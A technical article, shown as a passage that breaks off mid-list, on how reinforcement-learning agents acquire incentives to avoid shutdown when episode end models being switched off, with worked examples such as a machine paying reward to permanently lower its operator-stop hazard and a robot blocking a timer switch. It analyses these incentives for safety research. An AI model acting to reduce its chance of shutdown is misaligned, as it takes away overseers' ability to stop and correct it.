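# Survival incentives when an agent can affect its own termination and episode end stands for shutdown

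## Episodes, discounting and the risk of being stopped

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns what to do from numerical rewards. The program is called the agent, and whatever it acts on is its environment. A robot vacuum that scores a point for each clean square metre is an agent, and so is a chess program that scores 1 for a win. Neither scores anything after someone switches it off, so an important question for AI safety is whether such an agent has a reason to prevent its own shutdown.

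The most convenient mathematical model of shutdown is the end of an episode. An episode is one run of the agent from a start state to a point after which no more reward counts. An agent has a survival incentive if its expected reward rises when the chance of a stop falls. If its expected reward drops instead, the agent gains by stopping. Textbooks multiply later rewards by a discount factor, a number a little below 1, and note that discounting can also represent a fixed chance, at every step, that the run ends. This is correct only if the agent has no influence on when the run ends, but questions about shutdown mostly concern agents that do have some influence.

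### States, rewards and values

The standard model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Puterman and Chan (2022), in *Introduction to Markov Decision Processes*, define it by a planning horizon, a set of states, the actions available in each state, transition probabilities and rewards. At each time step, the agent observes the current state and picks an action. It then receives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. "Markov" means that once you know the current state and action, the rest of the history does not improve your forecast of the next state.

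Suppose a machine receives a reward of 1 per step for as long as it runs, and for the moment nothing can stop it. It has one state, "running", and one action, "work". The course notes *Infinite horizon MDPs* use nearly the same example, a machine that brings in a dollar a day.

A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every state. The machine has only one policy, since it has only one thing to do. A trajectory is the sequence of states, actions and rewards in one run, and the simplest definition of the return is the sum of those rewards. For the machine this is 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite. MIT's course notes *Markov Decision Processes* point out that a policy that earns 2 per step should be better than one that earns 1, but both totals are infinite, so comparing them doesn't show which policy is better.

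The usual solution is a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t. With γ = 0.9, a machine that earns 1 per step has a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and a machine that earns 2 per step has a return of 20, so the second machine correctly ranks higher.

The value function V(s) is the expected return from following a policy from state s onward. It satisfies the Bellman equation, in which the value of a state equals the immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. The machine's next state is always the same state, so V = 1 + 0.9V. Solving this gives V = 10, which matches the infinite sum.

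The machine so far runs for ever, but many tasks end. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, calls a task episodic if the interaction terminates once the system enters a terminal or absorbing state. An absorbing state leads only to itself, here with reward 0 each time. MIT's notes give the example of an unreliable device for washing and painting objects. Once the operator presses "eject", the object comes out and stays out whatever buttons anyone presses afterwards, and all later rewards are zero. Formally the process still goes on for ever, but it adds nothing more to the return, so the same infinite sum covers tasks that end and tasks that don't.

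### Impatience, risk and convenience

The discount factor of 0.9 used above does not represent anything in particular. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, give two reasons to discount that can come from the environment itself.

One reason to discount future rewards is time preference. Money tomorrow is worth less than money today because of inflation and interest, and some people like to have things sooner. We write β for the weight that time preference puts on a reward one step later. The other reason is uncertainty about a termination that comes from outside the agent. Dewanto and Gallagher's examples are engine failure, the death of an organism and "someone shutting down a robot". We write h for the hazard, the probability that the run ends right after a given step.

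Where neither reason applies, they call the discount factor artificial. It is then part of the solution method, where it keeps sums finite, helps algorithms converge and reduces the noise in their estimates. A γ of 0.99 in a training script is therefore no evidence that anybody expects a one per cent chance of shutdown per step. Murphy applies the risk reading more broadly, taking the discount factor to reflect, in general, a probability of 1 − γ that the interaction ends at the next step. He works out that γ = 0.95 at ten steps a second corresponds to a lifetime of about two seconds. The arithmetic is correct, but it usually misdescribes a robot with that setting, because the robot will still be running a minute later.

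Dewanto and Gallagher list impatience and risk as alternatives, but nothing prevents an agent from facing both. Suppose the hazard is the same at every step. A reward t steps ahead is worth β^t of its face value if the agent is still running to collect it, and the agent is still running with probability (1 − h)^t. Multiply the two and the weight is [β(1 − h)]^t, so

γ = β(1 − h).

A given γ therefore says little about how much of the discounting comes from risk. Here are three versions of the machine, all with γ = 0.9 and all worth 10:

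| β | h | Value of the machine | Value with the hazard removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.95 | about 0.053 | 10 | 20 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 10 | infinite |

Which row applies matters only if the agent can affect the hazard. In that case, the first machine gains nothing by reducing the hazard, whereas the third has a strong incentive to reduce it.

### Why a fixed risk of stopping looks like discounting

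We assume for now that the machine is not impatient (β = 1) and add a second state, "stopped", which is absorbing and gives no reward. After each step, the machine moves there with probability h. *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) describes γ the same way, as an independent 1 − γ chance at every timestep of moving permanently to a rewardless "death" state.

The precise claim goes as follows. Let T be the number of steps in the run, and let R_t be the reward at step t, counting from 0. Suppose that

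- rewards are bounded, so that none is larger than some M in size;
- T has a geometric distribution, P(T = n) = h(1 − h)^(n−1) for n = 1, 2, 3, …, with h above 0;
- T is independent of the states the agent visits and the actions it takes.

Then for every policy, with γ = 1 − h,

E[R_0 + R_1 + … + R_(T−1)] = E[R_0 + γR_1 + γ²R_2 + …].

The equation equates expected undiscounted reward up to the stop with expected discounted reward in the same environment without a stop. Dewanto and Gallagher take the result from Martin Puterman's 1994 textbook on MDPs, where it is Proposition 5.3.1. Puterman and Chan restate it, call this source of discounting "rather surprising", and leave the proof as an exercise.

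The proof assumes that the agent continues forever and that a separate clock stops counting its rewards at step T. Let I_t equal 1 if the clock is still counting at step t (T > t) and 0 otherwise.

1. The reward up to the stop equals the infinite sum of the terms I_t·R_t, since every term after the stop is zero.
2. The expectation of this sum equals the sum of the expectations E[I_t·R_t]. Infinite sums do not always permit this exchange, but here the terms have a total expected size of at most M/h, which is finite.
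3. The clock is independent of the trajectory, so the expectation of the product splits into a product of expectations: E[I_t·R_t] = P(T > t)·E[R_t].
4. For the clock to be counting at step t, the run must have survived t chances of a stop, each with probability 1 − h. Hence P(T > t) = (1 − h)^t = γ^t, and the sum becomes E[R_0] + γE[R_1] + γ²E[R_2] + …, which is the discounted return.

If the agent is impatient, the derivation is the same except that every line has an extra factor of β^t, and the result is again γ = β(1 − h).

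If h = 0.1 and the reward is 1 per step, the discounted sum is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The other calculation gives the same total, because a run lasts 1/0.1 = 10 steps on average and each step is worth 1. The Bellman equation also gives this result. The machine continues with probability 0.9 and moves to a state worth 0 with probability 0.1, so V = 1 + 0.9V + 0.1 × 0, which is the earlier equation with a zero term added.

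The two set-ups have the same average return, but the returns are distributed differently. The discounted machine always returns exactly 10. The machine that can stop earns a total of 1 in a tenth of its runs, stops within seven steps in slightly more than half of them, and runs for more than twenty steps in about 12 per cent; the standard deviation of its return is about 9.5. This difference doesn't matter to an agent that maximises expected reward, and because the averages are equal for every policy, the best policy in one set-up is also the best in the other. A risk-averse agent would prefer the discounted machine, and the proposition doesn't show that the same policy is best for such an agent in both set-ups.

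### The assumption that carries the proof

The geometric distribution and the independence of the clock enter the proof at different places, and they are not equally important here.

The geometric distribution matters only in step 4. It makes the hazard constant and known, so a machine that has already run for fifty steps has ten more left on average, the same as a new one. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl, 2022) covers the case where the hazard is constant but unknown. Survival is then evidence that the hazard is low. If the agent's initial beliefs about the hazard follow a gamma distribution with parameters a and b, then in continuous time the expected hazard after surviving to time t falls to a/(b + t), and the chance of surviving to time t is 1/(1 + t/b)^a. This survival curve is hyperbolic rather than exponential, so no single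 γ fits it, and the best policy can change as time passes. Step 3 still holds, because the survival curve, whatever its shape, weights rewards in the same way for every policy.

Step 3 requires independence. If the agent's choices affect when the run ends, P(T > t) differs from one policy to another, and even under a single policy the stop and the rewards can be correlated, so the product need not factor. Directly after stating the result, Dewanto and Gallagher warn that because γ is the same for all states, actions and times, this way of capturing random termination "may be inaccurate in cases where termination depends on states, actions, or both".

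Termination is exogenous if the agent's choices cannot affect its timing, and controllable if they can. It is easy to mistake controllable termination for exogenous termination. Puterman and Chan give the example of a foraging animal that may die of unanticipated causes, such as predation, independently of its decisions. That is a reasonable simplification for some animals, but an animal that can choose between open grass and a hedge can affect its risk of being caught by a hawk. Murphy's example of an episode with a random length is a conversation with a chatbot, and he notes that the length may depend on the chatbot's decisions. Less than a page later, he gives the general reading of γ as a chance of ending at the next step, which does not fit such a chatbot.

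### Letting episode end stand for shutdown

When episode end stands for shutdown, the model represents an operator switching the agent off as a move into an absorbing state, with no reward from then on. This assumes that the stop is complete, permanent and immediate, and that the agent's objective gives it a fixed stopping value, Z, which is zero unless the modeller chooses another number. Nothing that happens in the world afterwards counts, even if the agent set it in motion. A model with a single run and a single absorbing end leaves out forms that real shutdown often takes. An operator may request shutdown and leave the agent to comply, in which case the event of interest is the agent's response, before anything has stopped. Shutdown may also be reversible, as when an operator pauses a system overnight and resumes it in the morning with its memory intact, or partial, as when an operator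 withdraws one tool or stops one copy out of several. Not every episode end resembles a shutdown. *On the convergence of projective-simulation-based reinforcement learning in Markov decision processes* (2019) describes absorbing states as a theoretical construct and notes that in practice the agent returns to an initial state and starts again. Some episodes end only because the work is done, as when MIT's device ejects a painted object and the process terminates with a reward of 10.

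## Checking whether the agent can affect when it is stopped

Anyone modelling shutdown as the end of an episode first needs to know whether the agent's choices affect when the run ends. Let T again be the number of steps in the run. Termination is controllable if the distribution of T depends on the policy, meaning that P(T > t) differs between two policies π and π′ for some step t. If every policy gives the same distribution, termination is exogenous.

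The comparison covers every policy open to the agent, including ones nobody expects it to follow. Suppose a timer cuts the power to a cleaning robot at six every evening. If the robot can't reach the timer, T is the same whatever it does. If it could push a cupboard in front of the timer's switch, termination is controllable, even if it has never done so. An engineer who finds the same run lengths under two similar policies has therefore learned little, and would learn more by comparing policies that treat the operator and the off switch as differently as possible.

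Comparing the overall distribution of T under different policies can miss one kind of control. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the east or the west depot closes tonight, and the operator switches off any robot at the closed depot. A robot has an even chance of being stopped wherever it goes, so T has the same distribution under both choices. But if the west depot is busier when it stays open than the east depot is when it stays open, the robot does better by going west, because it then keeps running in the case where there is more to earn. Comparing policies separately for each possible outcome of the outside events reveals this control, because once the result of the toss is fixed, the robot's choice determines whether it stops.

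Causal influence diagrams provide a graphical version of the test. They have nodes for the agent's decision, the things that happen, and the utility the agent is trying to maximise, with arrows for direct influence. If no path of arrows leads from the decision to an outcome, the outcome does not depend on the agent's policy, as *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) notes. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) proves that a diagram with one decision is compatible with an incentive to control a variable if and only if a path runs from the decision, through that variable, to utility. In its example about schooling, the diagram allows an incentive to control class attendance and test results but not student illness. It would likewise allow no incentive to control an exogenous shutdown, because no path leads there from the decision.

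A diagram is "compatible" with an incentive if at least one model with the same arrows contains that incentive. To prove that a path is enough, *Agent Incentives* (2021) constructs a model in which every variable on the path copies the one before it, so that the decision determines the utility. Other models with the same arrows may contain no incentive. A diagram can therefore rule out an incentive to affect shutdown, but we need numbers to show that one exists and how large it is.

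### Four kinds of hazard

With a constant hazard, every policy faces the same risk at every step, so the proof in the previous section applies. The agent might benefit greatly from a lower hazard, but no action would lower it, so that possible benefit doesn't affect the agent's choices.

The hazard may instead depend only on time, as when an operator is more likely to switch machines off at night. Schultheis and colleagues show in an appendix that the probability of not having terminated by time t then equals the discount function. As with the unknown hazard in the previous section, no single γ fits, but the weights on rewards are the same for every policy. The agent can respond to this risk but cannot change it. For example, if a patient agent can take a reward of 1 now or 1.5 at the next step, it waits when the hazard in between is 0.1, since 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35, and takes the 1 when the hazard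 is 0.5.

A hazard can also depend on something the agent cannot influence, such as the weather. Stachurski and Zhang (2020), in *Dynamic Programming with State-Dependent Discounting*, give the mathematics for this case. They split the state into a part that the agent influences and an outside part z, and let the discount factor at each step depend on z. The weight on a reward is then the product of the discount factors up to that point. This product is random, but the agent's policy does not affect its distribution.

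Replacing a changing hazard with its average can give the wrong chance of survival. Suppose an outdoor robot has a hazard of 0.05 per step in a dry season and 0.15 in a wet one, the two seasons are equally likely, and the season lasts for the whole run. Using the average hazard of 0.1 gives a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten steps, but the correct figure is about 40 per cent, the average of 0.95^10 and 0.85^10. If the weather were instead drawn independently at each step, the average hazard would give the right survival curve.

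Stachurski and Zhang also show that the usual theory still works if, for some n, the expected product of the discount factors over n steps is below 1 from every starting z. For a patient agent and a finite number of outside states, this only requires that the weather can always reach a state with some hazard. They exclude the case where the agent influences its own discount factor, but in a footnote they cite other work that covers it.

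In the remaining case, the hazard depends on what the agent does. It can depend on the agent's actions directly, as when the agent disables a switch, or through the state, as when the agent walks into a room where stops are more common. A hazard that depends only on the state still belongs to this case if the agent can influence that state.

| What the hazard depends on | Weight on the reward at step t, for a patient agent | Does one constant γ reproduce it? | Can the agent gain by changing the hazard? |
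|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1 − h)^t | Yes | No |
| Time only | Product of 1 − h_i over earlier steps | No | No |
| An outside state z | Product of 1 − h(z_i) over earlier steps | Not in general | No |
| The agent's actions | Product of 1 − h(s_i, a_i) over earlier steps | Not in general | Yes, unless continuing and stopping are worth the same |

An agent may be able to affect when it is stopped even if someone else does the stopping, so classifying a system by who stops it can put it in the wrong row. *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues, 2022) studies "exogenous termination", in which an outside observer ends the run, for example a passenger who interrupts a self-driving car out of discomfort. In the paper's model, every action in every state has a cost that the agent does not know, and the observer adds up the costs. The hazard at each step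 is ρ(total cost − b), where ρ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) and b measures the observer's tolerance. With b = 4, the hazard is about 0.018 when the total cost is 0 and 0.27 when it is 3. Good behaviour can have a negative cost and lower the hazard. Since the agent's actions affect the hazard, this termination is controllable by the test above.

If all the costs are zero, the hazard is constant at ρ(−b), and the model reduces to ordinary discounting with γ = 1 − ρ(−b). (The paper gives the discount factor as ρ(−b), but that is the hazard.) Whether the agent can affect when it is stopped also determines how to classify Dewanto and Gallagher's example of someone shutting down a robot. The shutdown is exogenous if the person follows a timetable, but not if the person is reacting to the robot.

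### Why a single discount factor fails

When actions affect the hazard, step 3 of the earlier proof fails, but we can condition on the trajectory instead. Given the states and actions so far, the chance that the run reaches step t is the product of the chances of surviving each earlier step. So the value of a policy, if a stop is worth nothing, is

E[ Σ β^t · (1 − h(s_0,a_0))(1 − h(s_1,a_1)) … (1 − h(s_(t−1),a_(t−1))) · R_t ],

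where the sum runs over t = 0, 1, 2, … and the expectation is over trajectories in an environment that never stops the agent. This still looks like a discounted sum, but the weights now depend on the trajectory and therefore on the policy.

A small example shows how much this matters. Suppose a patient agent (β = 1) has two options at every step:

- Option A pays 1 and has a hazard of 0.1.
- Option B pays 2 and has a hazard of 0.5.

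An agent that always picks A runs for ten steps on average and earns 10, while one that always picks B runs for two steps on average and earns 4, so A is much better. But a planner with a constant γ values A at 1/(1 − γ) and B at 2/(1 − γ), so it ranks B first for every γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9 the values are 10 and 20, and with γ = 0.5 they are 2 and 4. Tuning γ cannot fix this, because the error comes from using the same γ for both options.

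Using a different number for each option does fix it. If we define

γ(s,a) = β(1 − h(s,a)),

option A gets a discount factor of 0.9 and option B gets 0.5, and their values come out as 10 and 4. This works in general. Feinberg and Huang (2015), in *On the Reduction of Total-Cost and Average-Cost MDPs to Discounted MDPs*, point out that one can move freely between two descriptions of the same problem. In one, the probabilities of moving to the next state add up to less than 1, and the missing part is the chance of a stop. In the other, the probabilities add up to 1 and each state and action has its own discount factor. The textbook *Dynamic Programming* (2024) lets the discount factor depend on the next state as well, and gets the standard results, including an optimal policy, as long as every discount factor is at or below some number b < 1. An agent facing a hazard meets this condition if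 it is at all impatient, or if every action carries at least some minimum risk. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) goes a step further and treats the discount factor as one more variable in the model, with its own equation.

So the link between stopping and discounting still holds, and the usual methods for finding the best policy still work. But a single number chosen before the policies are examined can no longer represent the risk.

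A problem in which the agent affects its chance of being stopped can sometimes be converted into one with a constant γ, but that γ can only account for the risk that no action avoids. The risk that depends on the agent's actions has to go into the transition probabilities. Feinberg and Huang show that, under some technical conditions, this conversion is possible and preserves the optimal actions if the expected length of a run has a limit that holds for every policy. In the example, we can set γ = 0.9 to account for the hazard of 0.1 that both options share. Option B's extra risk then stays in the model as an explicit move to the stopped state, with probability 4/9. The chance of continuing under B is 0.9 × 5/9 = 0.5, the same as before the conversion.

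### What a lower hazard is worth

To find the size of the survival incentive, we write the Bellman equation with the hazard h(s,a) and the stopping value Z in it:

V(s) = max over a of r(s,a) + β[(1 − h(s,a))·E V(s′) + h(s,a)·Z].

The agent gets its reward for the current step. Then it either continues to a next state s′, with probability 1 − h, or stops and gets Z, with probability h. The expectation E V(s′) is over next states given that the run continues. With Z = 0, this is the same as using the discount factor γ(s,a) above.

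Now compare two actions with the same reward and the same chances for the next state. One has a hazard of h and the other has a hazard of h − Δ. Their values are

r + β[(1 − h)·E V(s′) + h·Z] and r + β[(1 − h + Δ)·E V(s′) + (h − Δ)·Z].

Subtracting the first from the second leaves

βΔ(E V(s′) − Z).

This is the most reward the agent would give up to lower the hazard by Δ for one step. This quantity is negative if stopping is worth more than continuing, and the agent would then give up reward to raise the hazard.

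With β = 1 and Z = 0, the value of continuing is 10 for the machine that receives a reward of 1 per step at a hazard of 0.1. Removing the hazard for one step is worth 0.1 × 10 = 1, the same as one step's reward. Removing it for one step, ten steps from now, is worth only about 0.35, because the machine has a 35 per cent chance of still running by then.

Economists reached the same formulas by studying what people would pay for safety. Rosen (1988), in *The Value of Changes in Life Expectancy*, gives death a constant utility and shows that only the difference between the utilities of life and death affects choices. This difference corresponds to E V(s′) − Z. He finds that removing a risk at some age is worth the expected present value of the consumer surplus a person would enjoy from that age on. The value of removing a later risk falls with the interest rate and with the chance of dying before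 reaching it.

An agent can often reduce its hazard by degrees, for example by spending more time on maintenance. It should keep doing so until the next small reduction would mean giving up more than β(E V(s′) − Z) in reward per unit of hazard. An observer who knows how much reward the agent gives up for each reduction could infer how much it values survival from how far it reduces the hazard. Ehrlich and Yin's *Explaining Diversities in Age-Specific Life Expectancies and Values of Life Saving* does something close to this for people, jointly estimating mortality risks and the private value of saving a life as "dual variables".

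### How much an agent would pay for a lasting reduction

A lasting reduction in hazard is worth far more than a one-step reduction because it also raises the value of continuing. Suppose the machine can stop work for one step, losing that step's reward and a further c, to lower its hazard permanently from 0.1 to 0.01. The hazard is still 0.1 during that step.

If the machine is patient and does nothing, it earns an average reward of 10. If it makes the change, it has a 0.9 chance of surviving the step without reward, after which it earns 1/0.01 = 100 on average. Making the change is therefore worth 90 − c, so the machine should do it for any c below 80, which is eight times the average reward for doing nothing.

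With β = 0.9, doing nothing is worth 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.9) = 5.26. After the change, the machine is worth 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.99) = 9.17, but it has to wait one step and survive to get there, so the change is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 9.17 − c = 7.43 − c. The machine should pay up to about 2.17. The incentive falls quickly as impatience grows:

| β | Value of doing nothing | Value of the change, before paying c | Highest c worth paying |
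|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 90 | 80 |
| 0.99 | 9.17 | 44.77 | 35.60 |
| 0.95 | 6.90 | 14.37 | 7.47 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 7.43 | 2.17 |
| 0.8 | 3.57 | 3.46 | None |

When β is below about 0.81, the machine would not make the change even if c were zero, because it would lose more reward from the missed step than it would gain from running longer.

A planner might fold the original hazard into γ = 0.9 and treat this number as fixed. It then values doing nothing at 10 and making the change at 0.9 × 10 − c = 9 − c, because in its model the machine is still worth 10 after the change. So it never makes the change, however small c is. If the true β is 1, it passes up a gain of up to 80.

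The planner ignores survival because its model has no stopped state that an action could make more or less likely, not because γ is set to 0.9. If the model does contain such a state and the planner also applies γ = 0.9, then γ serves as β, and the planner will give up as much as 2.17 to avoid being stopped.

We also cannot measure the size of the incentive by watching an agent while its hazard is constant. The patient and impatient machines of the previous section, all with γ = 0.9, behave alike until one of them can change its hazard. Bommier (2007), in *Mortality, Time Preference and Life-Cycle Models*, found a similar problem in models of people. He compares the standard model, in which people are impatient by nature, with one in which they have no such impatience but are averse to risk over their lifetime as a whole. As long as mortality follows a given pattern, the second model can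 reproduce the predictions of the first almost exactly, but the two make radically different predictions about what happens when mortality changes.

### What makes the incentive smaller

Impatience limits the value of survival. If an agent receives a reward of at most 1 per step, its value cannot exceed 1/(1 − β), which is 10 for β = 0.9, even if it runs forever. There is no such limit for a patient agent (β = 1).

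Risks that the agent cannot avoid have the same effect. Suppose a patient machine faces a power failure with probability 0.1 at each step, on top of the probability h that an operator stops it. Its chance of continuing is now 0.9 × (1 − h), so 0.9 replaces β in the earlier calculation. This machine, too, would give up only 2.17 to reduce h from 0.1 to 0.01. *Health and (Other) Asset Holdings* (Hugonnier, Pelgrin and St-Amour, 2012) builds this kind of limit into a model of human mortality. The death rate in the model has a constant part, for risks such as accidents and certain cancers, and a part that falls as a person's health improves. However much people invest in their health, the constant part limits their chance of survival.

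This limit holds only if the agent can't control the outside risk. If the machine could also install a battery that made power failures harmless, protecting itself against the operator would be worth 80 again. Each reduction in risk makes the others more valuable, so assessing them one at a time can be misleading.

The incentive is also small when the agent has little left to gain. Suppose a patient machine has n jobs left, each taking one step and giving a reward of 1, and gets no reward after that. The jobs can wait while it makes the same change as before. With 100 jobs left, it would give up a reward of up to about 47 to make the change, but with ten left, only about 2.1. With three jobs or fewer, it would not make the change even if it had to give up no reward, because the risk of being stopped during the extra step outweighs the benefit. Once the last job is done, continuing and stopping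 both have a value of zero, so the incentive is gone.

This depends on the rewards ending when the work does. A machine that earns a single reward for painting a fence has nothing left to gain once the fence is painted. But if it earns a reward for every step that the fence stays painted, and rewards stop counting when it stops running, it still has a reason to keep running, even though the job looks just as finished to a person watching.

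### Chosen mortality in economics

Economists moved from fixed to controllable mortality over several decades. Yaari (1965), in *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer*, treated mortality as fixed and weighted the utility of consumption at each age by the chance of being alive then. The discount rate is then the mortality rate plus the rate of time preference, which is the continuous-time version of γ = β(1 − h). Fishburn (1978), in *Ordinal Preferences and Uncertain Lifetimes*, set out axioms for the preferences of a person with an uncertain lifetime, and argued that his theory was fairly reasonable only if the chance of survival did not depend much on past consumption. Michael Grossman had already published a model in 1972 in which people choose how much to invest in their health and die when it falls below a threshold. Guasoni and Huang (2019), in *Consumption,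 Investment, and Healthcare with Aging*, criticize this model because people in it know exactly when they will die and a rich enough person could choose to live forever. Ehrlich and Chuma (1990), in *A Model of the Demand for Longevity and the Value of Life Extension*, dealt with the second problem by assuming diminishing returns to health spending. In their model, people who start out with more wealth choose longer lives, but the date of death is still certain. Ehrlich's *Uncertain lifetime, life protection, and the value of life saving* (2000) made death a matter of chance and let people spend money to lower the risk, which corresponds to a hazard of h(s,a). Hugonnier and his co-authors show, using an approximate solution of their model, that people can plan their finances separately from their health if mortality is exogenous, but have to plan the two together if it is not.

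## Choosing a mathematical form for action-dependent termination

When the hazard depends on the agent's actions, a modeller can put it in the transition probabilities or the discount factor. If it depends on the agent's past conduct, the state must also include some record of that conduct. On simple problems these forms all lead to the same optimal policy, but they differ in what else they can represent and in the modelling mistakes they make likely. Some of those mistakes give the agent an incentive to end a run when the real task has no such incentive.

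### Stopping probabilities and absorbing states

Lloyd Shapley's *Stochastic Games* (1953) already let the probability of stopping depend on actions. In Shapley's model, two players each choose an option at every position, and the pair of choices determines a payment from one player to the other, the probability that the game stops, and the probability of moving to each next position. The probability of stopping is again one minus the sum of the probabilities of moving. If one player has only one option at every position, the game becomes a single-agent decision problem with hazard h(s,a).

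Shapley assumed that every pair of choices carries some risk of ending the game, which excludes an agent that can make itself completely safe. If the smallest of these risks is h_min, the chance of surviving t steps is at most (1 − h_min)^t. If no single payoff exceeds M, the expected total is then at most M/h_min. With M = 1 and h_min = 0.01, no strategy can have an expected total above 100.

An absorbing state makes the missing probability explicit, and a model can have several of them. Suppose a delivery robot's run can end because it has delivered its parcel, because an operator stops it, or because it falls down the stairs. Give each ending k its own absorbing state, with probability h_k(s,a) and stopping value Z_k. The value of taking action a in state s is then

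r(s,a) + β[Σ P(s′|s,a)·V(s′) + Σ h_k(s,a)·Z_k],

where the first sum runs over the next states and the second over the endings. The modeller can now calculate how likely an operator's stop is under any policy and can give it a different value from a finished delivery. A discount factor holds only the total chance of continuing, so it treats all three endings alike and gives each a value of zero. Adding the term β·Σ h_k·Z_k to the reward restores the correct values, but the model still has no record of why a run ended.

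Absorbing states are less convenient in training, where the agent has to return to a start state for each new episode. White (2017), in *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning*, objects that absorbing states mix up the environment with the task. If one agent has to reach the kitchen of an office and another the conference room, the building is the same, but each task needs its own absorbing state. White therefore keeps the environment the same across tasks and uses the discount factor to specify where each task ends.

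### Attaching the discount to a state

A state-based discount γ_s(s′) depends only on the state the agent enters. Setting it to 0 for a state means that no reward after the agent arrives there counts. This works only if every transition into that state ends the task.

White shows the problem with a chain of three states, s1, s2 and s3. The agent starts in s1, can move left or right, and receives −1 per step. Moving right from s3 completes the task and returns the agent to s1 for another attempt. Setting γ_s(s1) = 0 cuts off later rewards when the agent completes the task, but also when it moves left from s2 to s1, which doesn't complete anything. Setting γ_s(s3) = 0 instead cuts off the last step, which should count, and fails to cut off the next attempt.

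The table gives the values for an agent that moves right with probability 0.75 in every state. White gives the discounts and the policy. To calculate the values, we also assumed that moving left from s1 leaves the agent in s1.

| Move | Correct value | Value if γ_s(s1) = 0 | Value if γ_s(s3) = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right from s2 | −2.93 | −2.54 | −1 |
| Left from s2 | −6.04 | −1 | −4.11 |
| Right from s3 | −1 | −1 | −4.11 |

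Setting γ_s(s1) = 0 also changes the best policy. From s2, the agent moves left, because that incurs a penalty of 1 and everything afterwards is ignored, whereas finishing the task takes two steps and incurs a penalty of 2. From s1, it does best to keep bumping into the left-hand end of the chain, since each bump counts as another arrival at s1. It never completes the task and incurs a penalty of 1 per step forever, but its objective counts a total penalty of only 1.

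Adding a fourth state between s3 and s1, with γ_s(s4) = 0, solves the problem, because the agent can enter s4 only by finishing.

### Attaching the discount to a transition

White's own solution is a transition-based discount γ(s,a,s′), which depends on the state the agent leaves, the action it takes and the state it enters. The return from step t is

G_t = R_(t+1) + γ_(t+1)·R_(t+2) + γ_(t+1)·γ_(t+2)·R_(t+3) + …,

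where γ_(t+1) stands for γ(s_t, a_t, s_(t+1)), and R_(t+1) is the reward for the action taken at step t. Each reward is multiplied by the discounts of all earlier transitions, so a single zero removes everything after it. In the chain, γ(s3, right, s1) = 0 ends the task, and every other transition keeps a discount of 1. Moving left from s2 into s1 now has its correct value, without a fourth state.

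State-based discounts can represent the same tasks if the modeller adds enough states. White proves this by inserting an extra state into every possible transition and giving that state the transition's discount. With n states and |A| actions, this can take a total of |A|n² + n states, or 21 for the three-state chain. The chain needed only one extra state because only one of its transitions needed a separate discount.

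The discount γ(s,a,s′) = β(1 − h(s,a,s′)) represents a risk of being stopped, where h(s,a,s′) is the chance of a stop during that transition. White shows that if the discount on a transition is random, only its average affects the expected return. For a patient agent (β = 1), a 90 per cent chance that a transition ends the run therefore has the same effect on expected return as a fixed discount of 0.1.

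When the chance of termination depends on the next state, each next state's value must be multiplied by its own chance of continuing before averaging. Suppose a robot with no time discounting crosses a hall and is equally likely to arrive at a dock, where nobody stops it, or in a corridor, where an operator stops it half the time. Continuing from the dock is worth 8, and continuing from the corridor is worth 4. The expected value is 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 4 = 5. Multiplying the average chance of continuing, 0.75, by the average value, 6, gives 4.5, which is too low because robots that survive the crossing are more likely to be at the dock. A discount γ(s,a) that ignores the next state gives the right answer only if the transition probabilities are conditional on survival, which here makes them two-thirds for the dock and one-third for the corridor.

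Changing a transition-based discount can also change the agent's goal, whereas changing a constant γ may not. White averages the discounted value of a policy over the states the agent visits in the long run. With a constant γ, this average equals the policy's average reward per step divided by 1 − γ, so the ranking of policies by this measure is the same for every γ. With a transition-based discount, the ranking can depend on the discounts, so they need to be chosen as carefully as the rewards.

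### A discount of zero does not switch anything off

White tests the different discounts on a simulated taxi that must collect a passenger and drive to a destination on a small grid. Each step carries a penalty of 1, except for a successful pickup or drop-off. Turning adds a small extra penalty, which doubles when the passenger is on board. The best route to the passenger therefore depends on which way the taxi needs to face afterwards.

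White treats the pickup as the end of a subtask and compares three discounts:

- With a "soft" termination, the pickup has a discount of 0.1, and every other transition has 0.99. The taxi approaches the passenger in a direction that suits the onward journey, and its total reward is −7.7.
- With a "hard" termination, the pickup has a discount of 0. The taxi minimises turns on the way to the passenger and then has to make more expensive turns afterwards. Its total reward is −8.
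- With a state-based discount of 0 for being at the pickup point with the passenger on board, the taxi never completes the trip. It collects the passenger, drives one square away and returns, over and over again.

The taxi circles because each trip back to the pickup point cuts off all later costs. Going back gives a return of −2.6, while driving to the destination gives a lower one. As in the chain, the agent can enter the discounted state without doing what was supposed to end the subtask, and it gains from this because the later rewards that no longer count are negative.

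The taxi also keeps driving after the pickup, even under hard termination. A zero discount makes the agent ignore later rewards when choosing its earlier actions, but the car still moves and incurs penalties. The same equation can describe a taxi collecting a passenger or an operator cutting the power, so a modeller who uses γ = 0 for shutdown has to establish separately that the system stops acting. If the system keeps acting, it chooses its actions before the boundary without considering what it will do afterwards, and the model does not yet include a shutdown.

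### Deriving the discount from preferences

White introduced transition-based discounts for practical reasons. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, asks what discount a rational agent should have if we begin with its preferences. The objects of preference are "prospects", each consisting of a starting state and a policy to follow from there, and lotteries over prospects. Pitis assumes seven axioms:

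1. Asymmetry: if the agent strictly prefers one lottery to another, it does not also strictly prefer the second to the first.
2. Negative transitivity: if it does not prefer p to q or q to r, it does not prefer p to r.
3. Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which one it prefers.
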